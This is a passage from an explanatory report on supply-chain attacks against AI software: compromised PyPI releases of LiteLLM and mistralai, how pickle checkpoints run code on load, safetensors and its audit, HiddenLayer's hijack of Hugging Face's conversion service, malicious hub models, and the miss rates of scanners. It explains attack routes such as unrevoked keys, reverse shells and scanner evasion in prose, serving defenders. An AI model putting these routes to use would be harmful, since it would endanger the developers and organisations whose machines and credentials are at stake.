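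The third package, mistralai, is the official Python package for calling models from the French developer Mistral. On 11 May, researchers at Aikido Security found a hostile version, 2.4.6, containing code that ran when a program imported the package. This version was part of a campaign they called Mini Shai-Hulud, which hit more than 170 npm packages but only two on PyPI, according to a notice from LiteLLM.

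LiteLLM published the notice to reassure its users. LiteLLM calls Mistral's models through direct web requests and never installs Mistral's package. Two programs that do the same job can therefore have different exposure, and the only way to tell is to check what each one installs.

In all three attacks, the attackers published malicious versions under the real package's name, so they must have controlled an authorised account or release job. This alone doesn't show whether they stole a token, took over a person's account or exploited a flaw in the build system.

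### LiteLLM 1.107.0: a key that nobody revoked

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the build steps in its release process, moved to trusted publishing, began signing releases and hired Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, to help investigate. Attackers published another malicious version seven months later.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's own account of the attack. On 27 May someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system that let AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

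The key still worked on 10 October, 136 days later, when an attacker used it to get into the Agent Platform. There the attacker found a GitHub token that the agents used to submit their changes. An agent that proposes code changes needs very limited access, but this token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions. GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker could use it without passing that check.

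The attacker spent that evening collecting more credentials. They added temporary branches to LiteLLM's internal repositories, with build jobs that sent out any secrets the jobs could read, and deleted the job records a few minutes later. This gave the attacker two engineers' GitHub tokens and access to several other internal systems. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker was mainly looking for keys to AI companies' model services.

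Nothing visible happened for the next eleven days. On 21 October the attacker tried to change the repository that controls releases so that it would build LiteLLM from a lookalike repository. The change needed approval from a small group of people, which the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to turn off the approval requirement.

The one remaining safeguard was LiteLLM's rule for releases. Normally an engineer has to start a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office has to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed the rule earlier that week so that it could release fixes more often, and any two engineers could now do both steps. The attacker had tokens for two engineers. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, so relaxing it probably did more to make the attack less noticeable than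 to make it possible.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the timing of the final steps, all in UTC:

- 11:40: version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI
- 11:46: the Docker images follow
- 11:54: the attacker finishes deleting records of the release jobs
- 12:06: Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack
- 13:23: PyPI quarantines the release
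- 14:20: LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images

The release was on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters and on Docker's registry for more than two and a half hours. Jensen and Wang learned of the attack shortly before 13:00, nearly an hour after Machluf had reported it. They said the Docker images took longer to remove because they had to wake the people with access, as the release had come out at 4:40 a.m. in California.

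Outsiders spotted October's hostile release after 26 minutes, compared with 79 minutes for March's. The time from the first report to the quarantine barely changed, from 72 minutes in March to 77 in October.

### What version 1.107.0 did

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) analyzed the release on the day it came out. The malicious code ran every time Python started, as it did in one of the March versions. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, build-system secrets, browser passwords, tokens for AI tools and the model keys stored in LiteLLM's database. It also installed a backdoor that checked every hour for instructions and could download and run new code.

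*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), analyses the same combination of startup code, credential theft and remote loading of further code.

Unlike an ordinary password stealer, this malware also installs a backdoor. Changing every password on an infected machine doesn't help for long if attackers can use the backdoor to steal the new ones.

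Singh also compared the release with LiteLLM's public code. The hostile files weren't in any public commit, and the release's source files didn't match the version of the code it was supposed to come from. Someone who made this comparison before installing would have had good reason to stop. Checking the signature would not have helped because, according to LiteLLM, its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the release.

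*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That is roughly 470 a minute, compared with 780 in March. The rate may be lower because more users now pin LiteLLM or wait before taking new releases, but the package's normal traffic may also have changed, and the two counts come from different organisations.

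Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were using the stolen credentials to check which AI models each Amazon cloud account could use. Wiz said this fits LLMjacking, a fraud in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account at the owner's expense. Martin noted on 26 October that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker. Australian police have charged two men who they say belong to TeamPCP, but that group is linked to the March campaign.

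After the October attack, LiteLLM removed all but one trusted account from its GitHub organisation and assumed that the attacker had all of its credentials. In November it also stopped using a stored key to sign releases. LiteLLM's description of the attack is fairly believable because it is unflattering to the company. Singh independently reached the same main conclusion, that the hostile code did not come from LiteLLM's public repository.

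### Comparing the seven attacks

| Package and date | Way in | Time available | Downloads | Aim | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Same name on a second registry | About 5 days | Over 2,300 | SSH keys and personal files | Training |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Build-system flaw, then an unrevoked token | About 12 hours for the first version | — | Mining cryptocurrency | Training and running image models |
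| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | Publishing token stolen through Trivy | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 | Credentials | Calling models |
| Xinference, April 2026 | Publishing access of some kind | — | — | — | Serving models |
| Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, April 2026 | Publishing access of some kind | — | — | — | Training |
| mistralai 2.4.6, May 2026 | Publishing access of some kind | — | — | Probably credentials | Calling models |
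| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Unrevoked key, then stolen GitHub tokens | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | About 49,000 | Credentials and lasting access | Calling models |

Dashes mark missing figures.

Only torchtriton involved confusion over names. The Ultralytics attack began with a flaw in the build system, and both LiteLLM attacks depended on stolen credentials. But these categories overlap a lot, because attackers often use a weak build system to get a credential, or a credential to get into a build system. The attackers got LiteLLM's token in March because its build system exposed it to a scanner, and the second pair of Ultralytics releases was published with an ordinary token.

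Slow revocation of credentials also contributed to two of the attacks. Ultralytics and LiteLLM both knew that something had gone wrong but left a working credential in place. Attackers used Ultralytics's within days and LiteLLM's after more than four months.

The packages differ in how directly they are involved in training. Lightning, the PyTorch nightly builds and Ultralytics are training software, though Ultralytics is for image models much smaller than a frontier language model. Xinference serves trained models, while LiteLLM and mistralai send requests to them. Of the ten direct dependencies of Ai2's OLMo-core, only PyTorch appears in the table, and only for its nightly builds.

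Packages for calling models also matter to training. Developers use models to write training examples and to grade other models' answers, and a package like LiteLLM is a convenient way to do both. Hostile code in such a package could directly reach the data and scores, as well as any passwords on the machine.

No public report on any of the seven appears to describe altered weights or training data. For the releases that researchers analyzed, this is decent evidence about what the attackers wanted, which was mostly credentials and, in one case, free computing power. It's much weaker evidence about what happened afterwards, because the researchers examined the packages, not the training clusters of the companies that had installed them, and the October backdoor could fetch new code every hour.

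## Why can loading a saved model run code, and what does safetensors change?

In all seven attacks, the hostile code arrived in a package. Hostile code can also arrive in a saved model, depending mostly on the file format.

Saving a model means serializing it, or turning data in memory into a file that a program can load later. Python's built-in format for this is pickle, which PyTorch's save and load functions use by default, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*.

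### How pickle works

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding data, whereas many other file formats only describe it. Python carries out these instructions in order when it loads the file. This lets pickle save almost any Python object, including custom types written for a single project.

Suppose a program saves a date. Python represents dates with a class called `date`, which is part of a module called `datetime`. In plain English, the instructions in the file are roughly:

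1. Import `datetime` and find `date` in it.
2. Take the saved value, 5 December 2026.
3. Call `date` with that value and keep the result.

A pickle file contains the name of an object's class but none of the class's code. The Python documentation's *pickle* page explains that this is deliberate, so that when a developer fixes a bug in the class, old files load with the fixed version.

By default, when Python loads a pickle file, it imports any class or function the file names and calls it with the arguments the file supplies, without checking what it does. Someone who writes the file's instructions by hand can pick any function available on the machine, including ones that run system commands. They don't need to find a bug in pickle, because this is how the format normally works. The Python documentation tells people to unpickle only data they trust.

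The call happens during loading, so inspecting the object afterwards can't prevent it. Python's pickletools module can list a file's instructions without running them. Python's documentation suggests signing files with a secret key so that a program can detect later changes. That could work well for a lab's own checkpoints, but it wouldn't help if the file was already malicious when someone signed it.

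A PyTorch checkpoint is a ZIP archive made up mostly of weights stored as raw numbers. It also contains a small pickle file with instructions for assembling them into tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions). That pickle file is enough to make loading the checkpoint dangerous. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes hostile PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded remote-control malware, and two of the files were only 495 bytes long. PyTorch files often end in .pth, as do the Python startup files that the LiteLLM attackers used, but the two kinds of file are unrelated.

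### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

With the `weights_only` option on, PyTorch's load function reads the pickle instructions with its own, stricter loader. This loader can't import anything while reading the file and calls only the functions and classes on an approved list. The list covers what a file of ordinary weights needs, such as tensors and a few basic Python types. If the file names anything else, loading stops with an error, though users can add items they trust to the list.

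For years the option was off by default. PyTorch began warning about a change in version 2.4 and turned the option on by default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki illustrated the danger with the example of an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who had recently attacked training on a large cluster, partly by putting code into model checkpoints. So a checkpoint isn't necessarily safe just because it came from within the company.

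In April 2025, PyTorch disclosed a flaw, found by Ji'an Zhou, that let a file run commands on the machine even in the restricted mode, with `weights_only` on. The flaw is numbered CVE-2025-32434 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as affected. Zhou's advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had called the mode safe and that people were using it for that reason.

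Version 2.6 fixed the flaw, so everyone who had the restricted mode by default also had the fix. The flaw exposed users of older versions who had turned the mode on themselves, following security advice. A lab that pins PyTorch to keep a long training run stable could easily have been one of them.

More flaws have turned up since. In PyTorch versions before 2.10, a malicious checkpoint loaded with `weights_only` could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code (CVE-2026-24747). A lab relying on `weights_only` has to keep PyTorch up to date.

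The restricted mode is much safer than ordinary pickle because an attacker first has to find a flaw in it. But PyTorch still follows instructions from the file, so the mode is safe only if no combination of permitted instructions can do harm. mikaylagawarecki claimed only that the new default would "incrementally improve" safety, which seems about right.

The mode can also be inconvenient. In the forum post *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a user couldn't load a model because the file contained a NumPy array, which isn't on the approved list. PyTorch's error message suggested either approving the NumPy function involved or turning off `weights_only`. According to the message, turning it off would probably work but could let the file run arbitrary code. Someone with a stalled training run might well turn it off anyway.

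### What is in a safetensors file?

Safetensors has no instructions to restrict. Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face created the format, which has three parts, set out in a specification on Docs.rs:

1. Eight bytes that give the length of the header.
2. The header, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position.
3. The numbers themselves, as raw bytes.

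The header can also include notes, but only as plain text.

Here is the header for a tiny model with two tensors. The first, `w`, has two rows and three columns, and the second, `b`, is a list of two numbers. F32 means each number takes 32 bits, or four bytes.

```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}
```

This header is 112 characters long, and each character takes one byte. The whole file is 152 bytes:

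| Bytes, counting from 0 | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 112 |
| 8–119 | The header |
| 120–143 | The six numbers in `w` |
| 144–151 | The two numbers in `b` |

The positions in the header are counted from the start of the raw data, not the start of the file. For `b`, the header lists a start of 24 and an end of 32, so its first byte is at 120 + 24 = 144. The end is the position of the first byte after the tensor.

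A program loading this file reads the number 112, reads that many bytes of header, and checks that the sizes add up. `w` should take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes, which matches its positions. The program then copies the numbers into memory, and it never looks up a function named in the file.

Real files work the same way. In the copy of GPT-2 that Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* uses as an example, one tensor has 768 F32 numbers and runs from byte 223,154,176 to byte 223,157,248 of the data. That is 3,072 bytes, or 4 bytes for each of the 768 numbers.

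Because the header comes first, a program can also fetch it from a website to find out a model's size without downloading the weights, or load only the tensors it needs. Safetensors files load around 100 times faster than the alternatives on an ordinary processor, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The speed probably helped the format spread, since it gave people who weren't worried about security a reason to switch.

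### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI wanted outside confirmation that safetensors was safe before making it their default. They hired Trail of Bits, a security company, and two of its consultants spent the week of 20 March 2023 reviewing the code.

Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten problems. They rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and left one unrated. They praised the library's memory safety, which is largely because of the programming language Rust, but graded its arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak.

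The most interesting medium-severity problem was that the library didn't check for extra data after the last tensor. Someone could make a file that was valid in two formats at once, and two programs could load different models from it. To demonstrate this, the auditors made their report both a PDF and a ZIP archive, with four such files inside. The other medium-severity problems were a calculation that could overflow and too few tests using malicious files.

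Hugging Face fixed nine of the ten problems by late April, and the library now rejects files with extra data at the end. The company also tried to fix the tenth, which concerned tensors that contain no numbers, but undid the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors. The auditors wanted a future version of the format to replace JSON because different programs can read the same unusual JSON differently, but Hugging Face kept JSON.

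EleutherAI summarized the audit as finding no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That was a fair description of the format, but EleutherAI didn't mention the problem the auditors had left unrated. The safetensors repository included a script for converting old PyTorch files to the new format, and the script loaded each file with ordinary, unrestricted pickle. A hostile file could therefore run code on the machine converting it.

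Dahlgren and colleagues didn't rate this problem because they didn't know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its own servers. They recommended first adding a warning, and later either turning on `weights_only` or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the problem as resolved.

### HiddenLayer and the conversion service

By early 2024, Hugging Face was running the script as a free service. A user entered the name of a model, and an official bot converted it and proposed adding the new file to the model's repository. Anyone could request this for any public model, whether or not they owned it.

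On 21 February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer announced that it had run its own code on the service by submitting a specially made model. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that the service loaded models in the same unsafe way as the script. The confirmation prompt didn't prevent this because it appeared only when someone ran the script by hand.

The bot's access token was on the same machine, and an attacker could have used it to propose changes to any public repository on Hugging Face in the name of an official account. People had good reason to accept the bot's proposals, since they looked like security improvements. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had both accepted some. One of the Google models involved had 3.8 million downloads in a month. Users who converted private models were also at risk, because they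 had to give the service their own access tokens.

On the live service, HiddenLayer showed only that its code ran and could contact an outside server. It didn't take the bot's token, and it used a copy of the service it had built to test whether an attacker could stay on the machine and tamper with later conversions. It saw no sign of tampering in the Google model with 3.8 million downloads, but it raised the possibility that someone had already compromised the service. A swapped model would be hard to spot because nobody can read through billions of numbers. An owner worried about an old conversion could convert the original file again on an isolated machine and have a program compare the two conversions.

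HiddenLayer told Hugging Face before publishing so that Hugging Face could shut the service down or add safeguards. A user's copy of the converter, stored on Hugging Face in June 2024, loads files with `weights_only` on, which is only indirect evidence that the official script had changed by then. This was one of two changes that the auditors had recommended a year earlier, but the restricted mode then still had the flaw that Zhou later found.

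Hugging Face has continued to allow pickle files. In a 2024 post about its work with Wiz, whose researchers had also used pickle to run code on its systems, Hugging Face said that it had fixed the problems and had considered banning pickle. It decided against a ban because so many people still used pickle files, and chose to scan them and label the suspicious ones instead. It added that it might drop support later.

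### Who runs safetensors now?

Safetensors has since become the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face. The project moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and the Linux Foundation has held its trademark and repository since then, but Hugging Face says two of its people still lead the project day to day. They are working with the PyTorch team on using safetensors inside PyTorch itself. This could eventually matter more for security than the change of owner, because many people never change PyTorch's default way of saving models.

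### What safetensors doesn't protect against

A safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of them, not a model architecture, and the format's main security benefit is that loading those numbers shouldn't run code. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) is therefore too broad in claiming that the move minimizes "security risks associated with model architectures and execution".

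The safetensors format doesn't verify who made the weights. It has no built-in signature, and anyone can put any author's name in the header.

The safetensors format also doesn't show whether someone has altered the weights. In the 152-byte example, an attacker could replace all 32 bytes of data with different numbers and the file would still load normally. So HiddenLayer's attack would have been dangerous even if the bot had delivered valid safetensors files. Comparing a file's hash with one from a trusted source would reveal a change, but only if the trusted hash was computed before the tampering. The Hugging Face post also advises users to check who contributed a model and whether they signed their changes.

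Safetensors doesn't make the code around the weights safe. A model's repository can include Python code as well as weights, and Kemerer (2026) warned in September of a flaw in how Hugging Face's software handles some of that code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers who broke into the company in July 2026 got in through code that processes datasets, not through a weights file.

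### Where pickle remains in training

A lab that publishes its models as safetensors may still use pickle internally, because a training run saves more than weights. The optimizer, the part of the program that decides how to adjust each weight, has data of its own. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two extra numbers for every weight. At four bytes each, a model with 32 billion weights needs

32 billion × 2 × 4 bytes = 256 gigabytes

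of optimizer data, four times the size of the weights themselves at 16 bits each.

These numbers would fit in a safetensors file. But resuming a run after a crash also requires its settings, the state of its random-number generators and its place in the training data. Developers often store these as ordinary Python objects, which are easy to save with pickle. To use safetensors instead, they would have to convert the objects into tensors or text and back again.

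Old loading code can also stay in use for years. In April 2026, onnxruntime, Microsoft's project for running models efficiently, changed a script that resumes pretraining so that it explicitly turns on the restricted mode (*Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*). PyTorch had made that mode the default more than a year earlier, but without this change, people using older versions of PyTorch would not have had it.

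Programs also use pickle to send each other messages. A large training run involves thousands of separate processes, which mostly exchange raw numbers. When they exchange other Python objects, PyTorch's standard functions pickle each object before sending it and unpickle it on arrival. PyTorch's documentation warns that this is unsafe with untrusted data. It's usually reasonable within a closed cluster, because any process that can send such a message is already part of the job. It becomes dangerous when outsiders can reach the port where a program listens for these messages.

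Several widely used AI projects have unpickled data that they received over a network. Meta's Llama Stack, a set of tools for building applications on Llama models, did this until October 2024, when Meta switched to JSON after researchers at Oligo Security reported the flaw (CVE-2024-50050). In April 2025, the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, disclosed a similar flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 (CVE-2025-32444). It affected only people using versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 with Mooncake, an add-on that moves data between servers. vLLM also matters for training because developers often use it to generate the answers that a model learns from in reinforcement learning.

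In November 2025, Oligo reported that the same unsafe pattern had appeared in several other AI projects, partly because developers had copied code between projects. A lockfile would show that a lab had installed one of these projects, but not that some of the project's code came from vLLM.

Caches, where programs store results to avoid repeating work, can have the same problem. DiskCache, a small Python library that vLLM has used, saves some objects with pickle by default. An attacker who can write to the cache folder can therefore run code in any program that reads from it (CVE-2025-69872). This is less serious than the network flaws because the attacker must already have write access to the folder, but on a shared cluster many people and jobs may have it.

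Switching model files to safetensors doesn't fix any of these cases. Neither does `weights_only`, which applies only to files that PyTorch's load function opens. To protect messages and caches, developers have to replace pickle with a simpler format, as Meta did, or tightly limit who can reach the port or write to the folder.

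## How common are malicious models on public hubs, and do scanners catch them?

The benefit of Hugging Face's warning labels on pickle files depends on how many malicious models there are and how many of them its scanners catch. Published counts of problem models on the site range from about 100 to 51,700, mostly because groups counted different things.

### What the counts measure

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published in 2024, reported around 100 models with "real, harmful payloads". JFrog, which sells security software, had removed false alarms from the count. But it wrote that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face came from researchers and bug-bounty hunters (people who earn rewards for reporting flaws) trying to show they could run code. So it's unclear how many of the roughly 100 models were meant to attack anyone.

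One of JFrog's examples is hard to classify as either an attack or research. An account called baller423 uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets a stranger run commands on the victim's machine. The connection went to a South Korean research network. A similar model from another account had a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine, filled with fake passwords, to the attacker's server, and nobody sent a command before the connection ended a day later. JFrog suspected that the uploaders were researchers, but users had reported one of the second account's models as dangerous, apparently after loading it.

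JFrog has uploaded its own test models. Its manual, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, gives a model from the account MustEr as an example of a malicious model that JFrog's scanner found. The 2024 post attributes another MustEr model to JFrog's research team.

The largest figure comes from Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face. Its report *4M Models Scanned* reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models by 1 April 2025. That is an average of nearly seven issues per model, so the 352,000 figure is a poor measure of how many models have problems. Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. If each flagged model is one repository, Protect AI flagged about 3.7% of the repositories.

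Protect AI flags code execution "regardless of intent". This is sensible for a warning system, since harmful code can look innocent, but it makes the total a poor estimate of the number of attacks. Neither the 51,700 nor JFrog's 100 supports the claim that attackers had "systematically compromised" Hugging Face, though The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) cited both as evidence for it.

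*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a scanner built to find code that does something harmful. The scanner extracts code from models and dataset scripts, traces how data moves through that code, and looks for known attack patterns. Over three months, it checked more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Some of the malicious code stole browser passwords or opened reverse shells.

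| Count | What the group examined | Share | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog: about 100 | New uploads to Hugging Face | — | Models with harmful payloads |
| JFrog, as cited in Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*: 400 | Over 1 million models | About 0.04% | Models containing malicious code |
| Protect AI, an earlier count: 3,354 | Over 400,000 models | About 0.8% | Models using functions that can run arbitrary code |
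| Protect AI, April 2025: 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories | About 3.7% | Models with an unsafe or suspicious issue |
| Zhao and colleagues: 91 | Over 705,000 models | About 0.013% | Models whose code appeared malicious |

Probably no more than a few hundredths of a percent of models on public hubs are malicious. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,700. Their scanner may have missed some, and some of the 91 may have been tests, so the true rate of deliberate attacks could be higher or lower. Even at one in 7,700, a site with millions of models would host hundreds of malicious ones.

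### False alarms

The most downloaded models seem safer still. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with over 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of the files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and only 21 "unsafe".

Qin and colleagues read the instructions in the 21 files labelled "unsafe" and found them all harmless. Most were versions of Ultralytics' image-recognition models, which use a basic Python function called `getattr` to look up parts of an object by name. The scanner flags this function because attackers can use it too. The team also found nothing malicious in another 685 pickle files that had no valid scan result. They didn't report checking all the files labelled "safe" or "caution" in the same way, so those could include malicious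 files.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's public database and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 public code repositories. Because a flagged model is not necessarily malicious, this count doesn't measure how widely people use malicious models.

Those numbers may overstate the danger, because the model with the most references is one that Hugging Face made for software tests. The flagged model that people most often fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes) was Ultralytics' YOLO11. Qin and colleagues examined a file from that repository and judged it harmless.

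Nguyen and colleagues studied how developers load models. In the recurring patterns they extracted from 817 repositories, they found no code that checked who had made a model or whether its contents had changed. They also counted 533 places where programs loaded flagged models in ways that could run code. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safety setting, and in 261 the developer had omitted the setting or turned it off. Some of the 261 may be safer than they appear, because PyTorch now loads models in restricted mode by default.

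### Three malicious uploads

On 20 January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about two models that opened reverse shells. Hugging Face's main pickle scanner, PickleScan, hadn't marked either as unsafe. Their accounts had names like "glockr1" and "who-r-u0000", the models didn't imitate anything popular, and PyTorch's normal load function couldn't open them. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'*, Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an attack in progress. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to find threats in damaged pickle files.

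The next case came closer to a usable attack. On 27 March 2026 someone uploaded a model labelled as a version of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that its weights file was about 10 kilobytes, while a real model of the stated size would need around 300 megabytes. The file contained no weights, only code that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore.

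The fake model had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when researchers reported it. Every scanner on its Hugging Face page showed either "No issue" or "Queued". The uploader had exploited a gap in scanners that academics had already described, and the researchers believed this was its first use against a real platform. Hugging Face removed the model after the report.

The number of victims is unknown, because downloading the file did nothing until someone loaded it. PyTorch's restricted mode should have blocked the file in any up-to-date installation. This may have been another test, since the account was called LQCTestingSpace and its owner changed the files repeatedly over two days. Even so, anyone who loaded the file with an older setup would have given a stranger access to their machine.

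The third case was clearly criminal and didn't involve pickle. In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information from text. A repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the one important change, an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

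On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that someone had almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same script, most of them named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

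The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face disabled access to the fake filter. A safer weights format would not have helped, because the user had to run the attacker's script. The filter's popularity would also have been misleading, because the attackers seem to have faked it.

### Why scanners miss files

PickleScan and similar tools search a pickle file for function names without running it, then compare the names with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. This is quick and fairly safe, but it has two weaknesses.

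One reason scanners miss malicious models is that no list of dangerous functions can be complete. Python has a huge number of functions, and every package installed on a machine adds more. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a scanner called ModelScan and found that most of its misses involved functions that weren't on its list. Adding functions to the list helps, but many of them also have innocent uses, so each addition can cause more false alarms.

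The scanner also has to read the file in the same way as the program that will load it. PyTorch has gained several ways of storing and reading models over the years. If PyTorch can find and run instructions that the scanner can't find, the scanner may report an error, skip the file or mark it as clean. A busy user could easily mistake an error or a skipped file for a clean result.

### Detection rates

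Two studies tested scanners on files that researchers had already labeled malicious or harmless. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious models, some real and some made for research, and 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues reused most of that collection and added more, reaching 92 malicious models and 959 harmless ones.

The table below counts a malicious file as missed if the scanner failed to read it, because a failed scan gives the user no useful warning. All three older scanners failed to read seven of the malicious files. Qin and colleagues calculated each scanner's miss rate only from the files it could read, and by that measure PickleScan missed none. Some of the table's figures for the second test are calculated from their published percentages.

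| Tool | Test | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 9 of 84 | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | 40 of 84 | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Kellas and colleagues | 0 of 84 | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 0 of 84 | 20.2% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 16 of 92 | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | At least 7 of 92 | 28.7% |
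| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 10 of 92 | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0 of 92 | 0.7% |

PickleBall is a restricted loader like PyTorch's, not a scanner, but it bases its restrictions on the source code of the library that made the model. Both loaders blocked every malicious file in the test, but they also blocked many harmless ones.

The percentages for false alarms look small for some tools, but malicious models are so rare that false alarms would still far outnumber real detections. Suppose a lab uses ModelScan to check 100,000 pickle files, and that they are malicious at the rate Zhao and colleagues found, or about 13 in 100,000. With the results from the second test, ModelScan would catch

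13 × 76/92 ≈ 11 malicious files

and raise

100,000 × 4.9% ≈ 4,900 false alarms.

That is about 450 false alarms for each malicious file it catches. The real ratio could be quite different because the test files weren't a random sample of Hugging Face, but it would probably still be high enough for people to start ignoring the warnings.

DITTO, Qin and colleagues' own tool, tries to reduce false alarms by looking at how a file uses each function. It finds the pickle data with the same loading code as the user's program, simulates the instructions without running the risky ones, and uses a language model to check whether the result looks like normal loading. This takes about four seconds per file, versus about 0.2 seconds for the older tools.

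DITTO's results are promising, but they come from a test that its creators built, and they depend heavily on which language model it uses. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the usual DeepSeek model, but it made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Hugging Face's scanning has improved since JFrog's 2024 report. The site began showing Protect AI's results alongside its own in October 2024, and by April 2025 Protect AI had added four new kinds of detection and worked through more than 200 reports from outside researchers. JFrog joined later and claims that its scanner cut false alarms by 96%. But when Qin and colleagues tested the three older tools in the latest versions available in 2026, the seven unreadable files still got through. Neither they nor Kellas and colleagues tested Protect AI's commercial scanner or JFrog's, so those companies' claims are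 harder to judge.

A correct label also helps only if someone sees it. JFrog noted in 2024 that Hugging Face still let people download models it had marked as unsafe. Protect AI had pointed out in an earlier post that the warning appeared on the website but not when a program downloaded the model, which is how most research code gets its models.

### Abandoned and look-alike names

A model on Hugging Face is identified by its account name and model name, and code often loads a model using only these. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can register the name of a deleted account. The new owner can then upload a model under the old model's name, and programs that still use that name will load the new file.

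If an account no longer exists, programs that load its models fail, so somebody may notice. A change of ownership is harder to spot. When a company moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names, so old code keeps working. If the company later deletes its old account and a stranger registers the name, the stranger's model replaces the redirect, and the old code loads it without an error.

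Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose original accounts no longer existed. Unit 42 registered some of those account names, uploaded models that opened reverse shells, and gained access to the machines that ran them. Google's service ran the model in an isolated environment with limited access. The researchers then removed the hostile code. They also found reusable account names in thousands of open-source projects.

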